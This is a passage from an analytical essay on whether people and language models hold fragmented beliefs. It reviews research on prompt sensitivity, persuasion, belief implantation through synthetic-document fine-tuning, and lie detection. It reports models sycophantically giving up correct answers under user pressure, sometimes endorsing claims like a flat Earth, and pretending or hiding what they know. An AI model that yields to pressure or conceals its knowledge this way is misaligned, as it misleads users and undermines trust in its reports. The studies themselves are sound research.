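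The average of a person's two guesses at the same question tends to be more accurate than either guess alone. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) replicated this result in a preregistered study. Among 471 students who guessed twice in one session, the mean squared error was 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for the average. Among 140 students who made their second guess three weeks later, the figures were 517, 589 and 467.

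The effect of the delay matters more to fragmentation than the basic effect does, because three weeks should change which fragment is in use. In the original study, the average of the two guesses improved on the first guess by 47 when the second guess came at once and by 95 when it came three weeks later. In the replication, the gains were 48 and 50. When Steegen and colleagues compared the average with the second guess instead, the replication showed a larger gain after the delay, but the original study had shown no significant difference. They call the evidence on the delay mixed.

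A single vague belief would explain the main result just as well. Someone who thinks the share of airports is between 15 and 50 percent might answer 20 now and 40 later, and averaging the two would cancel some of the random error. Steegen and colleagues describe the effect as sampling from one distribution of possible answers in the person's mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right that a second guess adds noise, but averaging noisy reports of one belief usually gives a more accurate estimate. Outside the laboratory, averaging many guesses from one person is barely more accurate than averaging two guesses from different people, which suggests that most of a person's error is common to all their guesses.

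A Swedish survey of moral opinions offers even weaker evidence for two stored beliefs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to reverse two of the statements on a form after people had marked how far they agreed. For example, someone who had agreed that an action that might harm the innocent can be morally permissible could now appear to have agreed that it is forbidden. About 69 percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many then argued for the position they had just rejected.

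Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that these people held both beliefs. This avoids the conclusion, which Hall and colleagues found unattractive, that half of Swedes have no articulated views on the best-known moral issues of the day. But the experiment doesn't show that people held the opposite belief beforehand. The form gave them false evidence about what they had said a few minutes earlier, and a cooperative person can usually find an argument for a view that appears to be their own. Zaller and Feldman's model fits better, because someone who has considerations on both sides can defend either. Some people may also have changed their minds during the experiment, since Bendaña and Mandelbaum say the reversals affected later decisions.

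People can have a belief and fail to use it when they judge a claim. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when they know better. For example, people who could correctly name the kilt were more likely to believe that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots if they had already read that claim. The researchers call this "knowledge neglect". A familiar sentence is easier to process, and people sometimes take that ease as a sign of truth instead of consulting what they know.

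Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found that repeating a statement raises judgements of its truth by 0.37 of a standard deviation. This effect is small but well established, and its size varies widely between studies.

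These results don't require a second belief that the skirt is a sari, because the person may have one correct belief about kilts but answer from a feeling of familiarity instead. Bendaña and Mandelbaum prefer a stronger view, which they acknowledge is controversial, that people automatically believe every statement they take in and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and attention. Repeated falsehoods would then leave people with real false beliefs. However, a higher rating on a questionnaire is weak evidence of a lasting disposition to act on the claim.

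### When the wording changes the question

Framing experiments describe the same facts in different words. In the classic example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option.

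Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to avoid risk when they think of outcomes as gains and to accept it when they think of them as losses, and that the wording determines which way they think. This explanation doesn't involve stored beliefs about the disease. The effect is one of the more secure in psychology. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people and found the effect at roughly half its original size.

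The two groups may not have answered the same question. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will. On that reading the first description is better news, and the students' choices are sensible. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people read the numbers as minimums and that the effect vanished when the options specified exact numbers. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity but still found the effect. Different readings of the numbers therefore explain some of the difference in at least some experiments, but how much is still disputed.

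The same doubt affects another of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's examples. Craig Anderson and Kathryn Kellam led people to believe that firefighting is connected with willingness to take risks by having them think about how the two might be connected, then showed them data that contradicted this belief. Participants accepted the data and used them to answer general questions, but used their original belief to answer questions about concrete cases. They may have held both beliefs and used each for one kind of question. But questions about firefighters in general differ in content from questions about a particular firefighter, and someone can accept a weak trend without thinking it settles an individual case.

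### Cues that stopped working

Social priming research supports fragmentation less than it may seem to. In these studies, a brief, irrelevant cue was supposed to change how people behave. In the most famous one, from 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students rearrange words into sentences. Students whose words related to old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the study with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch and found no difference. In a second experiment, participants did walk more slowly, but only when the people running the sessions expected them to.

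In the same project that confirmed the framing result, Klein and colleagues tested two other priming effects. They tested whether a glimpse of the American flag makes people's political views more conservative, and whether a picture of money makes people more supportive of the existing social system. They found neither effect, but in their new version of the reporters question, the order of the questions still changed the answers.

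These failures don't affect the results on the fire, the two guesses or the repeated falsehoods, which other researchers have reproduced. But they remove what would have been the closest match to fragmentation's main prediction, that a cue which is no evidence about a question changes people's answers to it. In the reporters survey, the earlier question gave people a reason to answer differently, and in the fire and sari experiments, people had read the claim that later affected their answers. Place is the best remaining candidate for an incidental cue. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a long line of experiments in which people recall more of what they learned when they are back in the situation where they learned it. This is a real effect of setting, but a much weaker one than giving opposite answers in two places.

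## How to tell activation from belief change, pretence and noise

Suppose someone collecting old household remedies with a language model's help asks in passing whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the model answers yes. In another conversation, about a first-aid course, it answers no to the same question. The model may have two beliefs about knuckles and use a different one in each conversation. It may also have answered at random, understood the question in two ways, or gone along with the folklore to be agreeable.

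The argument that this is activation has four premises and a conclusion. Here p is the claim in question.

1. In one condition the system affirms p, and in another it denies p.
2. The two conditions differ only in an incidental cue, which is no evidence about p and does not alter what the question asks.
3. In each condition the system uses its answer in further reasoning.
4. When the first condition returns, so does the first answer, although the system has learned nothing in between.
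5. So both dispositions lasted throughout, and the cue only determined which one was engaged.

The conclusion is the best explanation of the premises, though they do not strictly entail it. If the cue had destroyed the disposition behind the first answer, something would have had to rebuild it, and by premise 4 nothing did. A system that works out its answer afresh each time, as Zaller and Feldman think people do in surveys, could also satisfy all four premises. This is compatible with the conclusion if a belief is a lasting disposition, because a disposition to work out the same answer in the same setting can last.

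Pretence is a bigger problem. An actor playing Hamlet affirms that his uncle is a murderer, reasons from this for three hours, denies it after the play and affirms it again the next night. He doesn't satisfy premise 2, because a play changes what people are asking of him, but an observer who didn't know he was acting could easily miss that. We therefore need a test for pretence as well as tests of the premises.

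| Test | What the tester does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks many times in each condition | Random variation |
| Relevance | Checks that the cue is no evidence about p and leaves the question the same | Belief change, or two different questions |
| Use in inference | Sets tasks that depend on p without mentioning it | Repeating words without relying on them |
| Return | Restores the first condition and asks again | Lasting belief change |
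| Resistance to challenge | Presses the system to doubt or defend its answer | Pretence |

### Repetition and relevance

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with noise by sampling five answers to each question. It defines a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. But a model that picks yes or no at random will still give five matching answers one time in 16. It will switch from five of one answer in the first condition to five of the other in the second once in 512 questions (2 × 1/2¹⁰), so an experimenter who tries a thousand questions should expect about two such cases from chance alone. The experimenter can correct for this by asking those questions again and counting only the new answers.

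Relevance is harder to judge. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to four small open models. When a model answered correctly, they told it they thought a particular wrong answer was correct and asked if the model was sure. The models gave up their correct answers 71, 74, 50 and 17 percent of the time. When a model answered incorrectly, they showed it a reference note with supporting evidence, and the models corrected 54 to 64 percent of their errors. Both replies often changed the answer, so a change alone doesn't show whether the model had a good reason for it.

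Ma and colleagues treat the user's insistence as pressure that carries no new information. That seems a little too strict, because someone's opinion is usually weak evidence for what they say. A model that abandons a correct answer 70 percent of the time gives this evidence far too much weight, but the evidence is still relevant. The models may also treat insistence and evidence similarly. Training one of them to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions cut its yielding by 33 points, but it also cut its corrections in response to evidence by about 50 points. A cue for testing activation can't be even weak evidence about p, which rules out most things a user might say about p.

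### Return, and what fixed weights prove

Premise 4 is hard to establish for people, because they remember their first answer and learn other things before the experimenter asks again. It is too easy to establish for a language model, because the weights are fixed. Entering the original text in a new conversation produces the first answer with the same probability as before, so the test can fail only by chance.

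Fixed weights don't show that a cue merely engaged an existing belief, because the weights would also stay fixed if the cue gave the model new information. Suppose a user mentions that Beatrice Ogden has moved out and left flat 23-H empty. The model treats the flat as empty for the rest of the conversation. It would be odd to say that the model had always believed this and that the message merely engaged the belief, yet the weights stayed the same throughout. If a belief changes only when the weights do, no prompt can ever change the model's beliefs.

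A woman is 20 percent confident that it will rain, and 90 percent confident that it will rain if dark clouds appear. When dark clouds appear, her confidence in rain rises to 90 percent. She has changed her mind about the rain, although her conditional probability of rain given clouds is the same as before. A model's weights fix something like a complete list of conditional probabilities, one for each text the model might read. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a conversation in this way. Each example in the context window counts as evidence, and the model's confidence in a hypothesis rises along an S-shaped curve as the examples accumulate.

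So it is still an open question whether a belief has changed in the conversation, meaning the instance together with the text in front of it. Testing whether the belief returns to its earlier state is awkward within one conversation, because the cue stays in the context window. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked small models for their stance on a controversial claim, tried to persuade them of the opposite, and asked again. They then asked eight unrelated questions before asking for the stance a third time. When they appealed to authority, GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance and kept the new one in 69 percent of trials, and changed it but went back in 21 percent.

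A model that switches stance and then goes back has not necessarily made the return that premise 4 requires, because a model answering at random would do the same in a quarter of trials. In a baseline without a persuasion tactic, GPT-4.1 nano switched and went back in 29 percent of trials, and switched and stayed in 52 percent. Staying doesn't show that the model has a new belief either, since its second answer is still in the context window and it may be keeping its answers consistent.

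For people, then, the return test can largely separate activation from belief change, but for language models we have to rely mostly on whether the added text is relevant to p. If the text gives the instance a reason to think differently about p, its answer may change because its belief has changed. If the text gives no such reason, activation is the better explanation, provided the answers also pass the tests for noise and pretence.

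### Use and resistance

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed tests of "belief depth", meaning whether a model believes something false that researchers have led it to say. They wrote 24 false claims and, for each, several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The claims ranged from plausible ones about recent news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

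They then tried three ways of implanting the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was editing the parts of the network that link the relevant concepts. The third was training the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that presupposed the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Only the second and third methods change the model's weights.

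To test whether models reasoned from an implanted claim, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The prompted models and the further-trained models relied on most of the implanted claims, though less on the most absurd ones, while the edited models mostly did not rely on them.

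Slocum and colleagues challenged both the prompted and the further-trained models in three ways. They told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while further-trained models usually kept it unless it was absurd. For example, one implanted claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they had rejected it. When told to use common sense, the prompted model replied that the amendment had been defeated, but the further-trained model insisted that it had passed by 52 percent to 48.

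Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting had not changed what the model believed. Their comparison with open pretence supports this. A model instructed to pretend a claim was true answered direct questions as if it were, but often dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations constructed so that a false answer would do real harm, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the further-trained model, at least for claims of middling plausibility. Testing only whether the model used the claim in its inferences would not have distinguished pretence from belief.

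The internal evidence is less clear. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model represents a statement as true. Standard probes classified most of the claims as true in both the prompted and the further-trained models. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to find any signal separating implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. These detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible of those the model had learned from documents.

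A model can also pass a test in one setting and fail it in another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is the study's closest example of activation, because the same weights produced both answers. But the request to criticise the text was itself some evidence that something in it was wrong.

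Any challenge has this difficulty, because it is itself an elicitation condition. A model that drops a claim under questioning may never have believed it, or the questioning may have engaged other beliefs that conflict with it. Lewis sincerely held one of his beliefs about Princeton until he considered all three together, and then he gave it up. Giving way is therefore only weak evidence of pretence, though resisting a challenge is good evidence of belief.

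A belief should not resist every challenge. When Slocum and colleagues staged a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, the further-trained models largely abandoned their false claims. But when the search returned the false account, the original model also moved away from what it knew, to a similar degree for most kinds of claim. A fair test would compare how much a doubtful belief and an established one change under the same challenge.

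An answer also doesn't show how firmly a system holds it. Someone with no prior view about a coin should estimate the chance of heads on the next toss as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. One head in two tosses gives 50 percent, and so do twenty heads in forty. But after sixteen more tosses with twelve heads, the first estimate rises to 70 percent and the second only to 57. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this firmness in nine open models as the number of new tosses that would carry the same weight as the earlier evidence. For an ideal reasoner, 64 earlier tosses count as much as 64 new ones. Depending on the model, they counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses when the text listed them one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts themselves, the range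 was 58 to 67 for both forms.

Li and colleagues argue that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it and reassess how much weight to give it from whatever text they reread. If so, a model's resistance to changing its answer within a conversation depends partly on the wording of the earlier text. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that six models gave up an answer during a persuasive conversation in about two-thirds of more than 19,000 cases, and that 62 percent of those changes came at the first turn. A model that changes its answer so quickly may hold it loosely or may defer to users, and these figures do not distinguish the two.

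Use in inference has a similar limit, because a model, like Jack, can use information for one task but not another. Li and colleagues found that telling the small model Llama 3.1 8B how often a coin came up heads changed its estimate of that frequency but had almost no effect on its prediction of the next toss. A list of actual tosses changed the prediction but had little effect on the estimate. An access table could include a row for each result, but neither would pass a test that required the model to use the information everywhere.

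### Hard cases

A prompt may contain a good argument. Ma and colleagues illustrate rational updating with a model that names Tchaikovsky as the composer of "Violin Concerto No. 1", then changes its answer to Bruch after seeing a note about Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1. This looks like belief change because the note is relevant, but several composers wrote a first violin concerto, and the note also shows which one the user means. The model may already have known that Bruch wrote one.

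Arguments in general raise this problem, because they can remind a system of what it already accepts as well as give it new information. A tester can check whether a language model already accepts each premise by asking it in separate conversations. If it does, and the argument only leads it to apply the premises to the question, the change is partly activation. Drawing a new conclusion from them would still be belief change, as it was for Watson when he worked through his logical sentence.

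A leading question supplies an answer, as the question about Gretl did for Lucille. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated what a user does, such as asking again, agreeing or objecting, from any answer the user suggests. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when asked again. Asking several more times corrected two of them and starting a fresh chat corrected none, so the errors were stable, not noise. When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected between 75 and 95 percent of them, depending on the phrasing.

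Tran also found that a plausible wrong answer from the user turned many correct answers into wrong ones, and that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 usually copied the user's words exactly when they corrected themselves. The models may therefore have been agreeing with the user rather than being reminded of answers they already knew. To distinguish recognition from agreement, a tester has to offer wrong answers as well as right ones. If Lucille nods at both "Gretl" and "Trudi", her nod is not evidence that she remembered the name.

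Ambiguity can look almost exactly like activation. Asked whether a tomato is a fruit, a model may say yes during a conversation about botany and no during one about cooking. Each answer can stay the same when the question is repeated, come back when its setting does, guide further reasoning and hold up when challenged. The example fails only on relevance, because the setting changes what "fruit" means, so the model never affirms and denies the same thing. Asking in both conversations whether a tomato is botanically a fruit should make the difference disappear. In the knuckle example, the model may likewise have taken the question in the conversation about remedies to be about what people used to believe.

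An instruction to answer falsely also changes the task. A model that follows it consistently can pass the tests of repetition and use, and will give the false answer again whenever the instruction is repeated. Testing whether the answer survives a challenge is more useful, as Slocum and colleagues' pretending model showed, but the tester first needs to know what the model says without the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* therefore establishes the model's default belief and counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief. It also discards questions that the model ordinarily gets wrong, so its method can detect a model hiding what it knows but is not designed to study sincere mistakes.

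A model can also play a role as if instructed to, even when nobody intended to give such an instruction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily take a description of a situation as an invitation to role-play. An experimenter may write "You work in a bakery where cakes bake at 450°F" to give the model information, but the model may treat it as the opening of a story.

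One way to test whether a model is pretending is to interrupt the role-play. An actor will stop playing Hamlet if the theatre catches fire, and Slocum and colleagues used harmful situations for a similar purpose. But a model might treat the interruption as part of the role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on Chalmers to distinguish a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it, so that the role's views have become its own. If a model kept up a role through every interruption and relied on it in every task, a dispositional account of belief would give little reason to still call it pretence.

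### Ten rounds of discussion

A long conversation can combine all these difficulties. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read texts, and then asked the same questions again. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated views after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated views on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side.

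Geng and colleagues define a belief shift as any change in a model's answers or choice of actions once the extra text is in its context window. Such a shift can happen while the weights stay fixed, and it could reflect belief change, activation or pretence. The paper's title describes it as belief change, and the results partly support that reading. GPT-5 also changed 40.6 percent of its choices when the researchers asked what it would do or gave it tools to act with, so the new views affected more than its words.

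The debates fail the relevance test because each model gave reasons to try to persuade the other. Geng and colleagues also chose questions on which models from different companies disagreed, which probably left more room for persuasion than usual. Half of the questions were about whether to help with a possibly harmful request, so a changed answer to one of those may reflect what the model was willing to do more than what it believed.

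The reading experiment is closer to activation. In a smaller test of Grok 4 with three conservative texts and ten political questions, Geng and colleagues blacked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. The model changed 90 percent of its answers after reading the full texts and 83 to 90 percent after reading the censored ones. The researchers conclude that the general outlook of the texts caused the shift, not specific information about each issue.

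A book that changed a model's view of cannabis without giving any reason to think differently about cannabis would be acting as an incidental cue. But the evidence is mixed, because Grok 4 also changed 77 to 90 percent of its answers when it read only the most closely related sentences, so either kind of text was enough in this test. A general outlook is also relevant, since an argument for tradition or personal freedom bears on many particular issues. The prompt also asked the model to summarise the passages that captured the spirit of the document, so some of its later answers may have continued in the author's voice.

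Some tests are missing, so other explanations are still possible. Geng and colleagues repeated their questions straight after the discussion or reading, and they leave how long the shifts last to future work. The rate of change also needs comparing with how often a model changes its answer when nobody has argued with it. Jeong and colleagues' baseline for GPT-4.1 nano suggests that this second rate can be high, but GPT-5 is a much stronger model and its rate may be far lower.

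Belief change within the conversation is a reasonable description of at least some of the shifts in the debates, since the window contained new arguments and the model acted on its new views. Activation can't be ruled out, because GPT-5 had probably met many of those arguments in training. One test would be to ask fresh instances, with no opponent, to list the considerations on both sides before answering. If their answers shifted as much as answers did in the debates, the debates were probably reminding GPT-5 of reasons it already had. If they shifted much less, the cause was either arguments the model would not have thought of by itself or the pressure of an opponent who kept disagreeing.

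## How far wording and setting shift what language models say

Ten rounds of debate give a model a lot of text to read, but most people who question a model change much less between conversations. They reword the question, reorder the possible answers, or mention why they need the answer. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much such changes matter.

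In one study, researchers asked several models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, some controversial, such as euthanasia in the United States, and some not, such as national parks. For each model, they compared answers to paraphrases of one question, to different questions on one topic, to multiple-choice and open versions of a question, and to its translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They scored inconsistency from 0, for a model that always gives the same answer, to about 0.46, for one that flips between full support and full opposition.

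Large models were at least as consistent as people on the two measures the researchers tested on both, which covered paraphrases of a question and different questions on the same topic. On the topic measure, where lower scores mean more consistency, Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and 84 people averaged 0.29. Scores varied widely around both averages. Llama 3, for example, scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while for OpenAI's GPT-4o the difference was about 17 percent.

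The score for euthanasia doesn't necessarily mean that Llama 3 contradicted itself, because a person can think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still not want it to be legal. Before post-training, the model scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights, so post-training seems to have produced most of the contrast. Developers may train models to take a firm line on some issues and to present both sides of others, but Moore and colleagues could not see the training data.

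All these questions were about values. Changes in a model's answers are easier to interpret on questions of fact, because a tester can check whether the first answer was right.

### Facts, easy and hard

The best current models can answer almost every easy question correctly, but they don't do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each group is based on a question that at least one model got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

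The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the questions, their average fell to 86 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of questions a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Random slips could explain much of the fall. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. In addition, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from questions that depend on seeing a picture correctly, which has little to do with what a model believes. For anyone looking for activation, the exam mainly shows how much noise to expect. Even without misleading prompts, the best models get a few easy questions in every hundred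 wrong, so a cue has to change more answers than that before its effect can be distinguished from noise.

Averaging over many versions of a question helps separate such slips from what a model knows. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions, each in 32 versions that differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples given first. A single version was a poor measure of which questions were hard for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 (1 means that other versions would give the same results). The average over all 32 versions had a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

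This fits a model with fairly settled knowledge and noisy access to it, much as in Zaller and Feldman's account of surveys. But the average would be just as reliable if each version always produced its own answer. Only the repetition test, which tries each version many times, would distinguish these explanations. No single correction would remove the variation, since wording mattered most for some models and the order of the options or the number of examples for others.

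Language models change their answers more often on harder questions when the presentation varies. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested a model called Jev and several ordinary language models on multiple-choice questions, each presented in eight ways. Jev changed its choice at least once on about 30 percent of easy questions and more than 60 percent of hard ones. On questions with ten options, 16 to 20 percent of its initially correct answers became wrong when the questions were easy, and 50 to 53 percent did when they were hard. Every other model also changed more choices on hard questions.

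The most likely explanation is guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer has to pick something, and the presentation can influence its choice. In two of the subjects, a model switched from one wrong answer to another on between 16 and 18 percent of all questions. Some of the correct answers that Jev lost were probably lucky guesses too. In these cases the model has no belief about the answer for the presentation to engage.

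### Other words for the same question

Light rewording of a prompt often doesn't change a model's judgement. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), researchers asked models to comment on posts from two online forums, one where people describe something they did and ask whether they behaved badly, and one where people defend unpopular opinions. The researchers gave each instruction in five wordings of similar meaning. Usually about four of the five produced the same judgement, which the researchers considered relatively stable.

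That conclusion may be generous. The measure is the share of wordings that give the most common answer, so even random answers can score well. If there were only two possible judgements, a model that chose between them at random would score 69 percent. Four out of five is better than that, but the wording still decided the verdict on many posts.

Wording also shifts models' answers to surveys of values. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes work by Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), who gave a range of models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Paraphrasing the question, reordering the options, or doing both affected every model, though larger models were generally steadier. An earlier study by Haller and colleagues found that some paraphrases of statements from a political quiz turned a model's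 agreement into disagreement.

The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) varied the wording of an instruction telling a language model how to label data for business researchers. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and restructuring the clauses put them between 8 and 28 points away from the results of the other wordings. If the model had a settled belief about the data, its labels would not depend on the grammar of the instruction. It may instead form a judgement on the spot, in which case the labels are less informative about the data than their users suppose.

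Some paraphrases change the question by accident. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol to reword a survey question that makes sense only alongside its answer options. Without the options, the model misread the question and wrote five versions that nobody could answer with the original choices. An experimenter who used them would have mistaken confusion for a change of view. The study therefore included the options in its paraphrasing prompt and had a model check that they still fitted. Moore and colleagues checked their English paraphrases by hand and removed only 3 out of 657 on controversial topics for changing the meaning, so this problem can hardly explain their results.

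### The form of the answer

Fixed options are easy to score, but a model may favour an option because of its place in the list. *AuAu* (2026), a test of whether models lean towards authoritarian views, compared scores with the options in their usual order and in reverse. Reversing the order raised the average score by 0.03 when models had to pick an option and lowered it by 0.03 when they could answer in their own words. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. Models that scored high in one order also tended to score high in the other, with a correlation of 0.93 for fixed choices and 0.73 for free answers.

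Reversing the options can thus change answers to individual questions while leaving the average almost the same, if some answers move up and others move down. This matters little for comparing two models, but a great deal for finding out what a model thinks about one issue by asking once. Whatever its size, a preference for the first or last option is purely an artefact of format, because it doesn't depend on what the options say.

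Moore and colleagues compared fixed choices with free answers on the same topics, and found models generally somewhat less consistent when they answered freely. Yi, a mid-sized model, was 27 percent more consistent across a topic in multiple choice, and a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57 percent more consistent, but Llama 2 was 20 percent less consistent. A forced choice between support and opposition leaves no room for "it depends", so someone can tick "support" and then write two paragraphs of reservations without changing their view. The researchers also had to use another model to classify the free answers as support or opposition, which adds errors.

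Some changes in the form of a question call for the same information in a different way, as Jack's two questions about flat 23-H did. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to give numbers and to compare pairs of things. Suppose a model gives the correct lengths of two rivers but names the shorter one when asked which is longer. It has the facts it needs but, as the title suggests, uses a shortcut to make the comparison. People make the same kind of mistake when they know what a kilt is but still rate a false sentence about saris as true.

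To test for this, the researchers also asked for the smaller of two things as well as the larger, and paraphrased each question. A model that used its numbers would do equally well on the larger and smaller questions, while one that picked the better-known name would tend to get one of them wrong. An access table for a model that picked by name would list the lengths in the row for "How long is it?" but not in the row for "Which is longer?". This failure to use a belief is closer to activation than a preference for the first option is, because the form of the question determines whether the model uses what it knows.

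### Pressure from the user

Ma and colleagues found that models often give up a correct answer when a user disagrees, and *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* reports in its title that emotional context strengthens this tendency. Those tests mostly used ordinary questions. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for limits to this tendency by choosing claims that a person would hardly consider giving up. They define a core belief as one that many others depend on, so that a person would reject an argument against it, even one they couldn't answer, before giving it up.

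The researchers chose five propositions: that the Earth is not flat, that the Apollo moon landing was real, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and then eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In each conversation the model first rejected a false statement, such as that the Earth is flat. The user then pressed it over many turns without giving any evidence about that particular claim.

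Every model at some point either endorsed a false statement or said that it was suspending judgement. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns. The newer models held out longer and withstood pressure that had swayed the older ones. Sokol and colleagues observed that the models kept their position until they ran out of rebuttals, as people do when they defend a contested opinion.

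Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run. A model that gave way in one run out of ten on average would still have a 41 percent chance of being counted, so the study shows that these failures happen but not how often. It also counts suspended judgement together with endorsement, although a model that says it cannot be certain about the Earth's shape has changed its position much less than one that says the Earth is flat. Nobody put people through the same conversations, so the comparison with human core beliefs relies on other literature.

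A model that withdraws a proposition under pressure may still believe it. The prompts discouraged playing along, and the researchers did not count answers that a model marked as hypothetical, but a model can go along with a user without saying so. The model may have changed its belief during the conversation, or it may have been accommodating the user. Activation looks least likely, since the model would have to have already believed that 2 + 2 = 5.

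### Statements placed before the question

Putting a list of statements in a prompt can change a model's judgement of a fact the list doesn't mention. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 21 open models on true statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. They first asked each model whether each statement was true, false or neither. Then they asked again with 100 other statements before the question, and counted as retractions the statements that the model had called true the first time but not the second.

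The statements placed first were neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names that almost certainly did not appear in the models' training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The table gives the median share of accepted truths that the models retracted in two of the three subjects.

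| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names modelled on real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names modelled on fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Statements from fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Statements from fiction that are true in the story | 17% | 29% |

The differences were smaller for drugs. As a control, Dies and colleagues also used 100 true statements from the other two subjects, and the invented statements often unsettled the model's judgements more than these did. Shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements gave a similar pattern. They conclude that unfamiliar material unsettles a model's judgements more than familiar material.

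These effects are large for text that contains no information about the question, so the list seems to be a good candidate for an incidental cue. But it may change how the model interprets the question. After a hundred lines about cities like Norminsk, a reader could reasonably conclude that the exercise is about an imaginary world, or that most of the statements in it deserve "neither". Both "neither" and "false" count as retracting a belief, even if the model only became more cautious. A tester could check this by following the same list with a question that depends on the fact, such as what time zone the city of Surat is in. A model that still gave Indian time would have kept its belief about Surat, even if it had labelled the statement "neither" or "false".

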